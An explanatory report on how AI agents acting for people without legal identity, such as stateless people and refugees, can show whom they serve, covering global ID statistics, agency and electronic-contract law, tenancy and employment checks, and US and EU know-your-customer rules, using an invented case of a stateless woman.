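# Verifying whom an AI agent serves when the person has no legal identity

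## People without legal identity and what an agent must show on their behalf

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that acts for someone else, such as by signing up for a service, buying something or paying a bill. The person whose instructions and interests it serves is its principal. The relying party is the bank, shop, landlord or website that must decide whether to accept the agent's claims about its principal. Relying parties usually decide by checking a passport, a national ID card or a digital version of either. About 800 million people have no such document.

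In a hypothetical case that later sections return to, a stateless woman (no state considers her its national under its law) earns 180 dollars a month. She has a registration card from a refugee agency and shares a phone with her brother. She wants her agent to rent a room, open a bank account and pay her bills. The agent picks a bank, fills in her name and date of birth, and reaches a page that requires a photograph of a passport, national ID card or residence permit. Her registration card is not among the options. Whether the agent can proceed honestly depends on what the bank needs to know about her and what other evidence could show it.

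### Who lacks legal identity

Legal identity is a person's recognised civil status, which people normally show with a birth registration or a state document. People can lack legal identity, or any means of showing it, for several reasons.

The most common reason people lack legal identity is that nobody registered their birth. A child born a day's travel from the nearest registry may have an undisputed claim to citizenship but appear in no record, and she may still be unregistered as an adult. Refugees often had papers once, but left them behind or cannot safely ask the government they fled for new ones. Migrants may hold papers that were valid at home but are not accepted in the country where they now live. UNHCR's *Global Trends* (2026), the yearly report of the UN refugee agency, describes a Venezuelan boy in Lima who had no legal documentation and could not get healthcare there until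 he received a residency card in December 2025. Papers can also expire. In Iran, the annual card renewal that began in April 2026 requires health insurance and proof of residence for the first time, and UNHCR warns that the poorest holders may not get an extension.

Stateless people are a smaller group. UNHCR put their number at 4.5 million at the end of 2025. Its definition is fairly broad and includes people of "undetermined nationality", who lack proof of nationality and have links to more than one state, or whose country of residence thinks they may have a claim to nationality elsewhere. However, the figure is based on data from only 100 countries. Many others report nothing, including some with a known stateless population, and UNHCR expects the true number to be much higher.

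These groups only partly overlap. About 1.6 million of the 4.5 million stateless people are also displaced, most of them Rohingya from Myanmar. But Côte d'Ivoire has 931,000 stateless people who are not displaced, and Thailand has about 610,000. Stateless people may still have papers or records. Thailand registers people as stateless, and its total has stayed about the same for several years because new registrations offset grants of nationality. In Bangladesh, the government and UNHCR enrolled some 136,500 Rohingya by biometrics (bodily measurements such as fingerprints), so these people now have an official record but still no nationality. The villager whose birth nobody registered has a nationality but no record of it. The woman in the invented case has a document, but the bank does not accept it.

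### How many people, and how anyone knows

The latest estimate, from the World Bank's *Global progress in identification*, is that more than 800 million people, or one in ten worldwide, had no official proof of identity in 2024. The figure was 850 million in 2021 and just over a billion in 2017. Over half of those without proof in 2024 are children whose births nobody registered. According to Women's World Banking's *Why women lack ID* (2026), 412 million of the total, more than half, live in sub-Saharan Africa.

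Nobody counted these people one by one. As the World Bank's *Identification for Development (ID4D) Global Dataset* acknowledges, no single recognised measure of "proof of legal identity" covers every age, so the Bank's staff join two measures together. For adults they use mainly a survey, run alongside the Global Findex (the Bank's survey on how people use financial services), which asks whether people own an ID. For children they use birth registration rates that UNICEF compiles. Clark, Metz and Casher (2022), in *ID4D Global Dataset 2021*, set out the arithmetic behind the 2021 figure. They split each country's population at a cut-off age, typically between 15 and 18, and in effect calculated:

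people without ID = C × (1 − b) + A × (1 − a)

Here C is the number of children, b the share of under-fives with a registered birth, A the number of adults and a the share of adults who have an ID. The world total is the sum over 194 countries. A hypothetical country with 10 million children, 10 million adults, 60% birth registration and 85% adult ID ownership would have 4 million children and 1.5 million adults without ID, which gives some idea of why children make up most of the global figure.

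The estimate is uncertain partly because it applies the registration rate for under-fives to every child below the cut-off age, including fourteen-year-olds. Registered children also may not have a birth certificate to show, and in some countries the registration rate and the certificate rate differ by more than 25 percentage points. The adult survey covered 129 countries. For the rest, Clark and colleagues used ID agencies' records, voter registration or birth registration.

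They also warn against reading the fall from a billion to 850 million as a trend, because the data and the method changed between the two estimates. They put the real gain in coverage at potentially 100 to 200 million, a range that includes the full drop of 150 million. The later fall to 800 million is easier to trust, since the 2021 and 2024 editions both rely on the adult survey, but 50 million is not a large change for an estimate built this way.

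The number of stateless people counted by UNHCR equals less than 1% of the 800 million people without ID. Even if the true number were ten times higher and none of them had papers, they would make up under 6%. So most people without ID very probably have a nationality but cannot prove it. A simple remedy might be to send them to their own government for a card.

People without ID often cannot get one because registration requires other documents. Everyone must present a birth certificate to register for the national ID in at least 90 of the 175 countries that the World Bank examined for its previous edition, though at least 60 countries offer another route to people without the usual papers. Women's World Banking reports that roughly two-thirds of surveyed women without ID in Guinea and Togo said they lacked the necessary paperwork. Distance is as much of an obstacle, because a trip to the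 registration centre can cost a full day's wages. Foreigners may have no way to register at all. The World Bank could confirm that non-nationals are eligible for the national system in only 94 countries.

For people who want to use an AI agent, the most damaging effect of having no ID may be difficulty getting a phone number. About 41% of adults without an ID say they cannot buy a SIM card, according to the World Bank, and 155 countries require ID to register one. Online services rely heavily on phone numbers to open accounts and to send the codes that let people back into them. Someone who cannot get a number in her own name is likely to borrow one, so the relying party sees her brother's or a neighbour's number. The 41% is self-reported, and some of the remaining 59% may never have tried to buy a SIM, or may already use a relative's.

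Owning an ID card does not always help online, either. The World Bank found that in 2024, 2.9 billion people had no access to a digital ID that works for online transactions. Liang (2026) reported a slightly lower figure this September in *2.8B still excluded from digital ID as new gender gaps emerge*. Many of these people have a physical card. A clerk can compare the card with its owner, but an agent can only send a picture of it, which is weaker evidence.

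### Being a person in law, and proving which one

People without legal identity are still persons in law. Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and owe duties, which lets someone own a bicycle, be owed wages, sign a lease or sue over one. Article 6 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone the right to recognition as a person before the law, without requiring nationality or registration, so a birth certificate records someone who already has that right.

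Personality, identity and proof are distinct, and a person can lack one and still have another. A man whose passport burns in a house fire has lost a piece of proof, but his civil status is intact and the registry can issue another passport. A girl whose birth nobody registered has no recorded civil status, so a registry has nothing to reissue, yet she is as much a legal person as he is. Published figures tend to blur these distinctions. In one article, the World Bank first describes 800 million people as lacking "official proof of their identity" and later describes the same people as being "without a legal identity". The first description is closer to what the survey measures.

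For adults, the estimate is based on whether they have a national ID or something similar, so it can include people who have other identification. In the countries with the widest gaps in ID ownership between men and women, 27% of women without an ID said one reason was that they relied on another form of identification, such as a voter card. A refugee agency's registration card does not establish a person's nationality, but it does show that an organisation met her and recorded who she said she was.

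The bank turns away the woman in the invented case because it cannot tell who she is by the means it accepts, not because it has found her unable to hold an account or owe a debt. The bank chooses some of those means itself. Others come from customer due diligence, the checks that anti-money-laundering law requires of financial firms. In 65 of the 73 countries for which the World Bank had data, opening a bank account requires the national ID specifically.

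### Four different checks

People say "checking ID" for what are really four separate jobs, and an agent can get through one of them and fail the next.

Identification means collecting the details a person gives about who they are. For example, a bank does this when a woman's agent enters her name and date of birth into its form. At that point, the bank has only her word, relayed by the agent, that these details are true.

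Verification means checking those details against reliable, independent evidence. A bank could do this by asking the refugee agency whether its register holds a card with that number, name and photograph. It would learn much less from only looking at a photograph of the card.

Authentication means confirming that the person present now is the one who enrolled earlier. A cloakroom does this with a numbered ticket, without learning anyone's name. The bank might use a PIN or a face scan. But if it sends a code to the shared phone, it authenticates only the phone, because the woman's brother can read out the code as easily as she can.

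Authorization is permission for an agent to do specific things, within set limits and for a set time. "Pay the electricity bill, up to 15 dollars a month, until the end of June" is an authorization. It can be valid even if the bank doesn't know who gave it, and a certified copy of the principal's passport doesn't show that the principal gave it.

### Five questions inside one

When a relying party asks whom an agent serves, it is asking several questions that call for different evidence, and a name alone would not answer them all.

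1. Is there a real person behind the agent? Someone can run thousands of agents with an invented customer behind each.
2. Is it one person? A shop that gives every new customer a free month wants to know that fifty sign-ups are fifty people, and may not care at all who they are.
3. Is it the same person as before? A landlord who took a deposit in March needs to know that the tenant collecting the keys in April is the one who paid it.
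4. Which legal person is it? This is where a name and a civil status come in, so that a court can find the right party or a bank can screen the right customer.
5. Did that person grant this power? The agent needs some proof that its principal told it to do this particular thing. A delegation credential, which is a signed and checkable record of the powers a person has given an agent, is one way to supply it.

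A good state document largely establishes which legal person someone is. It also helps show that the person is real and, if the issuer prevents people from enrolling twice, that they hold only one identity. Together with a face check, it can show that the same person has come back. But it is no evidence that its holder gave an agent any authority. Anyone with a scan of a passport can give it to an agent, and the bank can't tell from the scan whether the owner or a thief sent it.

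The woman in the invented case is therefore at a disadvantage in proving which legal person she is. She is also at a smaller disadvantage on the other questions wherever relying parties use the state document as a shortcut for answering them. But she is no worse placed than a customer with a passport to show that she told the agent to open the account. The bank needs evidence of her instruction, which neither her card nor a passport can supply.

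## When a contract needs the principal's name

Most purchases do not need anyone's legal name, and contract law rarely requires one. A market trader who sells a bag of rice to a stranger for cash has made a valid contract. But some statutes on housing, work, phones and banking do require a name, even where the contract would be valid without it. A relying party therefore first has to decide whether the transaction needs the principal's name.

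### Contracts for people the other side cannot name

People have long used representatives to make contracts without revealing whom they represent. For instance, a broker may buy a house for a client who does not want the neighbours to find out. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), an influential summary of judge-made law in the United States, sorts principals by what the relying party knows about them (section 1.04):

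- A principal is disclosed if the relying party knows that the agent acts for someone and knows who that is. The contract is between the principal and the relying party, and the agent normally owes nothing under it (section 6.01).
- A principal is unidentified if the relying party knows that the agent acts for someone but not for whom. The contract binds the principal, and it normally binds the agent as well (section 6.02).
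- A principal is undisclosed if the relying party believes the agent is acting on its own account. The agent is a party to the contract, and so is the principal, provided she really had authorised the agent to make it (section 6.03).

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2025) explains why the agent's liability depends on what the other side knows. A seller has to judge whether the buyer can pay. If he doesn't know who she is, he can't look into her reputation or assets, so the law assumes that he is relying on the agent too. The rule also encourages agents to name their principals, because doing so usually frees them from liability. English courts, however, are slower to hold an agent liable merely because the principal was unnamed.

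The rule on undisclosed principals can leave a seller in a contract with someone he has never heard of, but he still has a claim against the agent he thought he was dealing with. Rasmusen (2004), in a study of the economics of agency law, argues that the rule is efficient. The seller can cancel the contract, however, if the agent falsely says that it acts for nobody and either the agent or the principal had notice that he would have refused to deal with the principal (section 6.11).

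None of these rules requires a state document. A principal counts as disclosed when the relying party has notice of who she is, which requires less than verification. An agent that gives a landlord the woman's name and shows him her refugee-agency card has arguably disclosed its principal, even if a bank would reject the card. She also doesn't need papers to appoint an agent. Under section 3.04, an individual can be a principal if she would have the legal capacity to do the same thing in person. Legal capacity depends on matters such as age and mental capacity.

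### What changes when the agent is software

A landlord can sue a broker whose principal is unidentified, but he cannot sue a piece of software, so it is difficult to treat an AI agent as such a broker.

Lawyers usually hold that software can't be an agent in the legal sense. Kleinberger (2011) writes in a textbook that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, describes this as the apparent consensus, but notes that the Restatement cites only one article in support and that several scholars disagree. Kolt mentions a possible compromise of applying agency law more readily to more autonomous software.

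Whether a court would treat an AI agent as a legal agent makes little difference to a landlord. Under section 3.05 of the Restatement, an actor's own capacity determines the extent of its duties and liabilities to third parties. Software has no legal capacity and owns nothing, so a landlord who won a claim against it could not collect.

If the software is instead a tool, the woman makes the contract herself, much as if she had typed the message. Courts and tribunals have mostly leaned this way. Desai and Riedl recount a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce*, the tribunal described the chatbot as "an interactive component" of the airline's website.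 The case concerned a company's own software, so it is only indirect authority on a customer's agent, but the same reasoning would make the woman a party to her tenancy whether or not the landlord knows her name.

When an AI agent rents a room for someone, the landlord can claim only against the tenant, whereas he could also have claimed against a human broker. Suppose the room costs 60 dollars a month and the tenant leaves owing two months' rent. Under the American rule, a broker who had not named her would normally owe the landlord 120 dollars. An AI agent owes him nothing, and he may not know where to find her.

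Someone or something has to fill that gap if the landlord is to give her credit. One option is for the operator, the company that provides the AI agent, to promise to cover unpaid rent up to some limit. The operator might be liable even without such a promise. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* argues that the customer could be the principal and the provider her legal agent, which would put the operator in the same position as the broker. But this depends on the facts and on the operator's terms of service, so a landlord would be unwise to count on it.

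A guarantor is a better-tested option. Her employer or a local charity could agree to pay if she does not, and the landlord could then check the guarantor's identity and finances instead of hers. A deposit also works, but it is expensive for people on low wages, and one of 120 dollars would take two-thirds of this woman's monthly pay. Some countries cap deposits, so a tenant cannot always make up for a lack of legal identity by offering more money. In England, for example, the Tenant Fees Act 2019 limits deposits to five weeks' rent for most tenancies.

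### Promising that the agent has authority

The implied warranty of authority (section 6.10) is a separate protection from the broker's liability for an unnamed client. The lawyer Ham explains in *Breach of Warranty of Authority* that anyone who purports to make a contract for another person implicitly guarantees that they have the power to do so. If they lack it, the relying party can claim damages, including what it would have gained if the principal had performed. The claim fails if the principal ratifies the contract, the agent gave notice that it was making no such guarantee, or the relying party knew that the agent lacked authority. Courts outside the United States also recognise this kind of liability, including in Singapore, according to Singapore Law Watch.

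An AI agent cannot give a warranty that is worth anything, for the same reason that it can't owe rent, but a person behind it might. Suppose the brother in the invented case uses the shared phone to set up an agent and, without his sister's knowledge, has it tell a landlord that it is renting for her. The contract does not bind her, but the landlord would have a good argument that the brother, acting through software, purported to contract for her and so gave the warranty himself.

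The operator's position is less clear. It did not choose the room or claim to know the sister, and its terms of service probably disclaim responsibility for what its customers do. But the exception in section 6.10 requires notice to the relying party, and a disclaimer in the operator's contract with the brother does not give the landlord notice. Operators that don't want to give a warranty should have their agents tell the other side, and relying parties that see such a notice should look for other evidence of authority.

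Software may disclose its principal more reliably than a human agent does. Desai and Riedl note that the law relies on the threat of liability to make human agents disclose their principals, which leaves them plenty of room to disobey, whereas developers can build disclosure into software. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) proposes that agents should identify themselves and the people they act for, but also points out that if a person is entitled to read a website anonymously, her agent should presumably be able to do so for her. A duty to name her would take away a freedom she has when she acts alone.

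The old category of the unidentified principal suggests a solution. An agent can disclose that it is an AI agent acting for a person but withhold her name, which is honest, unlike posing as a human customer. The relying party then knows what kind of deal it is being offered and can ask for a deposit, ask for the name or decline.

### What electronic-transactions law settles

In most places, software can make a valid contract, though relying parties may worry that it cannot. The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) dates from 1999, and every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. New York has its own statute on electronic signatures. UETA's definition of an "electronic agent" includes computer programs that act without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, reproduced in the Minnesota Revisor of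 Statutes' *Automated Transactions*, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did or of the terms they reached.

The Act's official comments treat the program as a tool of the person who uses it. They also allow for contracts with people who never give a name. In one example, a website visitor must click "I agree" to limits on how she may use information before she can download it. The contract can bind her even though the site never asked who she was. In a dispute, the site's owner has to prove that she was the person who clicked.

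Under Section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. The relying party can show this in any manner, including by showing how well a security procedure worked. A state document is one possible piece of evidence, and a PIN could also serve if only the person knows it.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly protects contracts made through electronic agents if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Baker McKenzie's *Legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) interprets this as confirming that software can bind the person it acts for, while letting courts decide when attribution is appropriate.

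The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It has no legal force until a country enacts it. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with an explanatory guide. Article 5 prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because no human reviewed the system's actions. Article 7 sets out how to attribute each action to a person. If the parties have agreed on a procedure, such as a shopping platform's rules, that procedure applies. Otherwise the action is attributed to whoever "uses the system for that purpose".

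The guide explains that this means the person with the strongest link to the action. The factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. This helps someone who borrows a phone. If the woman tells her agent to rent a room for her to live in, the contract is hers even if the handset and the phone contract belong to her brother. At least in principle, people without papers can prove the relevant facts as well as anyone else.

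UETA and the Model Law establish that the software's action belongs to some person, but they give only general guidance on how to find out which one. The UNCITRAL guide says that Article 7 does not deal with authentication or liability and does not displace the law of agency. The drafters also considered requiring parties to disclose information about their systems, such as the identity of the party deploying them, but left any such duty to other laws.

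The agent's mistakes are another weak point. Suppose the woman wants to rent by the month and her agent accepts a twelve-month lease. UETA lets an individual undo certain errors she makes when dealing with the other side's software, but not errors by her own software, so she would have to rely on the general law of mistake. The Model Law has an optional article that would help her only if she could not reasonably have expected the action and the landlord knew, or should have known, that she did not expect it. A limit on what the agent may sign would probably protect a tenant with little money better than either rule.

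### Signing without papers

A signature shows that someone intended to accept a document. It does not prove who they are, so a person can sign without an identity document or the ability to write.

Many legal systems accept a mark, such as a cross or a thumbprint, as a signature. California's Civil Code, for instance, lets a person who cannot write sign with a mark if a witness writes the person's name next to it and then signs their own name. A sworn statement signed with a mark needs two witnesses. The witnesses make it easier to prove later that the signing took place, and neither they nor the signer needs to show a passport for the mark to be valid.

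Electronic signatures are just as flexible. Under UETA, a signature can be a sound, a symbol or a process, as long as the person adopts it with the intention of signing and it has some link to the record. The official comments give a voice on an answering machine as an example. A woman who can't read the lease could listen to her agent read it aloud and record herself accepting it. The recording might even be better evidence than a typed name, because people who know her could recognise her voice. (This is less reassuring than it used to be, now that software can imitate voices convincingly.)

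The law sometimes requires the agent's authority, as well as the contract, to be in writing. Under section 3.02 of the Restatement, if the principal must put the agent's authority in a signed record, the contract does not bind her without one. There is an exception for parties whom she misled and who relied on that authority. In most US states, leases longer than a year must be in writing, and many states also require written authority for an agent who signs one. An AI agent could avoid both complications by negotiating a monthly tenancy or by letting the principal sign the lease herself.

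Notarised documents are harder because the notary must establish who is signing. UETA lets notaries work electronically but doesn't remove that duty. Many US states let a credible witness who knows the signer swear to her identity, if the notary knows the witness or checks the witness's ID. Someone without papers can get a document notarised there if she has such a witness, but her agent can't get it notarised for her.

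### When a statute requires identity anyway

Laws on electronic contracts do not override identity rules in other statutes. Under UETA, a transaction remains subject to other applicable law, and the Model Law has a similar clause. A landlord, employer or phone company may therefore face a penalty for skipping an identity check even though the contract is valid.

Tenancy law in England shows that a contract can be enforceable even when one party broke the law by making it. Under the Immigration Act 2014, landlords must not let a home to an adult whose immigration status disqualifies them from renting. To protect themselves from a penalty, landlords check every adult's status before the tenancy starts. The fine can reach £10,000 per occupier for a first breach and £20,000 for a repeat. Yet the Act provides that a breach does not make the tenancy agreement unenforceable, so a landlord who is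 fined can still be obliged to house the tenant.

The English check establishes whether a person has permission to be in the country, so lacking a nationality does not by itself make her fail. A stateless person with permission to stay can generally give the landlord an online code that opens a government record of her status. The landlord then compares the photograph in the record with her face, in person or on a live video call. Her agent can send the code and book the call, but she has to appear herself. A stateless person without permission to stay will normally fail, however much evidence she has of her identity.

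Employment is stricter than tenancy in many countries. In the United States, the Immigration and Nationality Act requires employers to verify each new employee's identity and permission to work on Form I-9. The employee completes part of the form and normally must present original documents within three business days of starting work. Some accepted documents, including the work permits issued to many refugees and asylum seekers, do not require a nationality. Independent contractors do not need the form, so an agent can often find customers for a seamstress without one. But businesses may not use a contractor they know lacks permission to work.

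In the Philippines, for example, the SIM Registration Act of 2022 keeps a new SIM card inactive until its user registers with personal details and a photo ID, and it makes giving a false identity a crime. A deposit or guarantor cannot help here, because the phone company asks for ID to comply with the law, not to make sure it gets paid. Without her own phone number, the woman may also struggle to satisfy relying parties that ask only for a stable contact.

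Banks must also carry out customer due diligence, though with exceptions that can matter a great deal to people without papers.

### Sorting the agent's tasks

The table sorts some common tasks by the minimum the relying party needs. A shop or landlord may ask for more, and a country's law may require more.

| What the relying party needs | Typical tasks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No name | Comparing prices; buying a download; topping up a prepaid electricity meter | The seller gets paid first and gives no credit |
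| A stable contact | Ordering a delivery; booking a repair; renting a room where no law requires a status check | The parties will deal with each other again |
| A verified legal name or status | Opening a bank account; starting a job in the United States; registering a SIM in the Philippines; renting a home in England | A statute requires the check |

Even the first row can be difficult, because an agent can't hand over cash. It needs a card, a voucher or a mobile wallet, and getting one may require ID. A sale that doesn't require a name can therefore still fail because the agent has no way to pay.

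For the room, the agent should first find out whether local law requires landlords to check a tenant's status. If it does, the agent should tell her which evidence the law accepts before she spends money on a viewing. If it does not, renting the room belongs in the second row. The agent can tell the landlord that it is an AI agent, give the name she uses, and offer her registration card as supporting evidence. It should also provide contact details that only she controls, since her brother may answer the shared phone.

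The landlord will reasonably want protection against unpaid rent. A monthly tenancy with rent paid in advance limits how much he can lose, and a modest deposit or her employer's guarantee could cover most of the rest. She can sign, or make her mark, when she collects the keys. A landlord who still insists on a passport is applying his own policy, and the agent can try to negotiate with him or look for another room.

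## What know-your-customer rules require of someone without papers

A landlord can often choose to do without a passport, but a bank has less freedom because anti-money-laundering law requires it to establish who its customers are, and regulators can fine it heavily if it does not. But the law is more flexible about evidence than most banks' application forms suggest. Whether the woman in the invented case can open an account therefore depends on both the country she lives in and how much effort a bank will make for a small customer.

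### Who must check, and whom

The international standard comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 countries set up in 1989. Countries write their own laws to match its 40 Recommendations, which are not law themselves, and FATF and its regional partners assess the results. Governments take the Recommendations seriously because a country that does badly can end up on a public list, which tends to make foreign banks wary of it.

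Under FATF's definition, anyone who takes deposits, lends, transfers money or issues means of payment as a business is a financial institution and must carry out customer due diligence. The operator of an AI agent probably takes on that duty if it holds or moves its customers' money, for example by letting the woman load 50 dollars into a wallet from which the agent pays her bills. It doesn't take on the duty merely because its software fills in a bank's form.

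An AI agent that makes payments for someone could be ordinary software in one country and a regulated payment service in another. In the United States, a business is generally a money transmitter if it accepts money from one person and passes it on to another person or place. Federal rules exempt firms that only supply a transmitter with communications or network access. In the European Union, a firm that starts payments from a customer's account at another bank needs authorisation even if it never holds the money. An operator can avoid being regulated as a payment service by leaving the money with a licensed partner, but the partner then has to verify the identity of the person without papers.

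Know-your-customer checks are meant to help investigators trace criminal money to someone they can prosecute, and to help governments keep people under sanctions out of the banking system. The duty applies to the customer because checking the software would serve neither purpose.

Opening the account in the operator's name would not avoid this problem. Banks must also identify the beneficial owner, and FATF's definition of that term includes the natural person on whose behalf a transaction takes place. A bank that knew the operator was paying the woman's rent with her wages would still have to ask about her.

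FATF's interpretive note to Recommendation 10 requires banks to verify the identity of anyone who claims to act for a customer and to confirm that the person is authorized to do so. An AI agent isn't a person, so the bank has nobody extra to identify, but it still has reason to ask whether the customer gave the instruction. US regulators explained in 2005 that when someone opens an account for a competent adult under a power of attorney, the customer is the account's named owner. By analogy, the woman is the customer when her agent submits the form.

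### Four duties and no list of documents

Recommendation 10 divides customer due diligence into four parts:

1. Identify the customer and verify her identity with "reliable, independent source documents, data or information".
2. Identify any beneficial owner and take reasonable measures to verify who that is.
3. Understand what the account is for.
4. Keep checking that the transactions fit what the bank knows about the customer.

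The woman can meet most of these requirements easily. If the money is hers, she is the only beneficial owner. The account is for wages, rent and bills, so 180 dollars arriving each month from the same employer would fit its purpose, but 5,000 dollars from six strangers would not. She can also state her name and date of birth. Her lack of papers is an obstacle only when the bank has to verify what she has told it.

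A bank must carry out these checks when it opens an account, handles a one-off transaction above 15,000 dollars or euros, handles certain transfers, suspects a crime, or doubts information it collected earlier. If it cannot complete the checks, it must turn the customer away and consider reporting her to the authorities. An agent should never guess at an answer to get past a form, because an inconsistency could put its principal under suspicion.

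The first duty is worded broadly. It covers data and information as well as documents, and it doesn't mention governments. Evidence is independent if the customer did not produce it herself, and reliable if the bank has good reason to trust how it was produced. A letter she typed would not be independent, and a membership card that anybody can buy would not be reliable. A refugee agency's record could be both, depending on how the agency checked her.

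FATF does not prescribe particular identifiers for opening an account, so where a country requires the national ID to open a bank account, as most of those in the World Bank's data do, the requirement comes from national rules. The exception to FATF's general approach is Recommendation 16, which lists details that must accompany payment transfers. The version FATF adopted in June 2025 requires the sender's name, address and date of birth on cross-border person-to-person payments above 1,000 dollars or euros. Countries have until the end of 2030 to apply it.

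Simplified due diligence means lighter checks where the risk of money laundering is lower. A bank might verify a customer's identity only once her account passes a certain threshold, update her details less often, or infer the purpose of the account from its type. It must still carry out all four due diligence duties, and it cannot use the lighter checks if it suspects a crime. FATF separately lets countries exempt an activity from some of its requirements, but only in narrow circumstances and where they have shown the risk to be low. A bank can skip identification altogether only if its national law contains such an exemption.

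### What FATF changed in 2025

In February 2025, FATF revised Recommendation 1, which requires countries and firms to match their measures to the risks they find. Countries must now allow and encourage simplified measures where risk is lower, and financial institutions must consider varying their checks according to the type and level of risk. Supervisors must review how institutions reduce risk, so that a partial understanding of that risk does not lead to excessive measures. FATF also replaced the word "commensurate" with "proportionate", which it defined as corresponding to the identified risk and effectively mitigating it.

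The change that matters most for AI agents is in how FATF treats customers who never visit a branch. It used to list remote business as an example of potentially higher risk, but now does so only where the institution has not taken appropriate steps to reduce that risk. An agent applying through a website is therefore not in itself a warning sign, although the bank may still want the principal to appear for a live face check.

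FATF followed this in June 2025 with new, non-binding guidance on financial inclusion. In one of its examples, Sweden's bankers' association and migration agency designed an online process for the agency to confirm an asylum seeker's identity so that she can open an account. In another, retail banks in Singapore offer limited accounts, with closer monitoring, to customers including people who have committed serious financial crimes.

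The Singaporean example makes it hard to argue that a seamstress earning 180 dollars a month is too dangerous to serve. But it doesn't solve her problem, which is proving who she is, because the bank already knows the former offender's identity. The Swedish process would help her more if she has a case with a migration authority that is willing to answer banks' questions.

### The United States: strict about the number, flexible about the proof

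The US rule for banks appears in eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. It treats the details a bank collects separately from the way the bank verifies them. Before it opens an account for an individual, a bank must normally collect four items:

- a name
- a date of birth
- a street address, or, for someone without one, a military post office box or the address of a relative or other contact
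- an identification number.

A US citizen must give a taxpayer identification number, which is usually a Social Security number. Anyone else can give a taxpayer identification number, a passport number, the number on a US immigration card, or the number of another government document that shows nationality or residence and has a photograph or similar safeguard.

A stateless person can meet this requirement with a document that shows residence. An asylum seeker with a US work permit can give the number on it. But a card from the UN refugee agency is not enough by itself, because the United Nations is not a government. A US citizen whose birth was never registered may be worse off than a foreigner, because the rule allows her no substitute for a taxpayer number.

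The rule lets banks open an account for someone who has applied for a taxpayer number but not yet received it. People who can't get a Social Security number can apply for an individual taxpayer identification number (ITIN), but the tax authority also asks them for identity documents, so this is little help to someone who has none.

Once the bank has the four items, it must form "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity" of the customer. It can do this with an unexpired government photo ID. It can instead contact the customer, compare her details with a credit bureau's records, a public database or another source, check references with other financial institutions, or obtain a financial statement. A bank that uses these alternatives must have procedures for people who cannot present an unexpired photo ID, for documents it doesn't recognise, and for customers who do not come to the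 bank in person. The woman and her agent would present all three difficulties.

Suppose a stateless man has a US work permit that expired last month. The bank can no longer treat the card as documentary proof, but he can arguably still give its number, and the bank could verify his identity through other records. If a woman has only a refugee-agency card, the bank could ask the agency about her, because the rule allows it to consult any suitable "other source", but it would still have no number to enter.

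The agency also cannot identify the customer on the bank's behalf. A bank may rely for this only on another financial institution that is subject to US anti-money-laundering rules and a federal regulator, and that certifies each year that it is carrying out the identification. This requirement would also exclude most operators of AI agents.

A bank may verify a customer's identity within a reasonable time after opening the account. Its procedures must cover how the customer may use the account in the meantime and when the bank should close it if verification fails.

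On May 19, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14406, which could make banks less willing to use this flexibility. The administration had reportedly considered making financial firms verify every customer's citizenship status, but the order did not require this, according to the law firm Cooley's *White House Issues Executive Orders Targeting Financial System Integrity, Fintech Innovation*. The order directs agencies to issue guidance and propose changes to regulations, according to another law firm's summary, Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Directing Federal Financial Regulators to Address Risks* (2026). It therefore did not by itself change what a bank must collect.

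The order *Restoring Integrity to America's Financial System* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury 60 days to issue an advisory to banks, and the Treasury has since issued it. The order required the Treasury to describe warning signs, including certain foreign identity documents, nominee accounts (which one person holds for another) and the use of an ITIN to open an account without verified lawful immigration status. Under the order, using an ITIN in place of a Social Security number or work visa might also call for enhanced due diligence.

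The order also told the Treasury to propose rules preserving banks' authority to ask about immigration status and permission to work when other signs of risk justify it. It asked regulators to consider changing the identification rule to account for the risks of consular cards, which foreign consulates issue to their own citizens. New limits on these cards would affect migrants who have a nationality but no US papers, but not stateless people, who have no consulate to issue them a card.

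The order does not ban ITINs, and as of July 2026 the text of the identification rule still allowed banks to accept them. But enhanced due diligence costs a bank money, and for a small account that cost may have much the same effect as a ban.

Part of the order's justification is an analysis of Chinese money-laundering networks, which found that foreign passport holders had used US accounts to help launder over $312 billion. Because these people had passports, the finding supports closer monitoring of account activity more than it supports turning away people who lack documents.

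### The European Union: a right to an account, if the bank can verify you

No federal law gives people in the United States a general right to a bank account. In the EU, the Payment Accounts Directive (2014/92/EU) gives all legal residents, including asylum seekers and people with no fixed address, the right to open a payment account with basic features. The right also covers people who have no residence permit but whom the state cannot expel for legal or practical reasons.

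Many stateless people may fall into this last group, because it is hard to deport someone whom no other country will admit. A migrant who has no permission to stay but whose own country would take her back does not have this right.

A basic account would cover everything the woman wants. It includes deposits, cash withdrawals, card payments, transfers and direct debits, either free or for a reasonable fee. The bank has to decide within ten business days of receiving a complete application, and if it refuses, it must normally give the specific reason in writing. It may refuse someone who already has a suitable account in the same country. Member states can ask applicants to show a genuine interest in having an account there, and they don't have to make every bank offer basic accounts.

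However, the bank must refuse if opening the account would breach anti-money-laundering law. The directive's preamble says banks should not use this as a pretext for rejecting commercially unattractive customers. But a bank that cannot verify someone's identity has a legal reason to turn her away, so the right to an account does not exempt her from the identity check.

From July 10, 2027, Regulation 2024/1624 will apply the same anti-money-laundering rules across the EU. Banks will have to collect a customer's names, place and full date of birth, and nationalities or, where applicable, statelessness and any refugee or similar protection status. They will also need her usual address and, where one applies, a national identification number. A legal resident with no fixed address can give a postal address where the bank can reach her.

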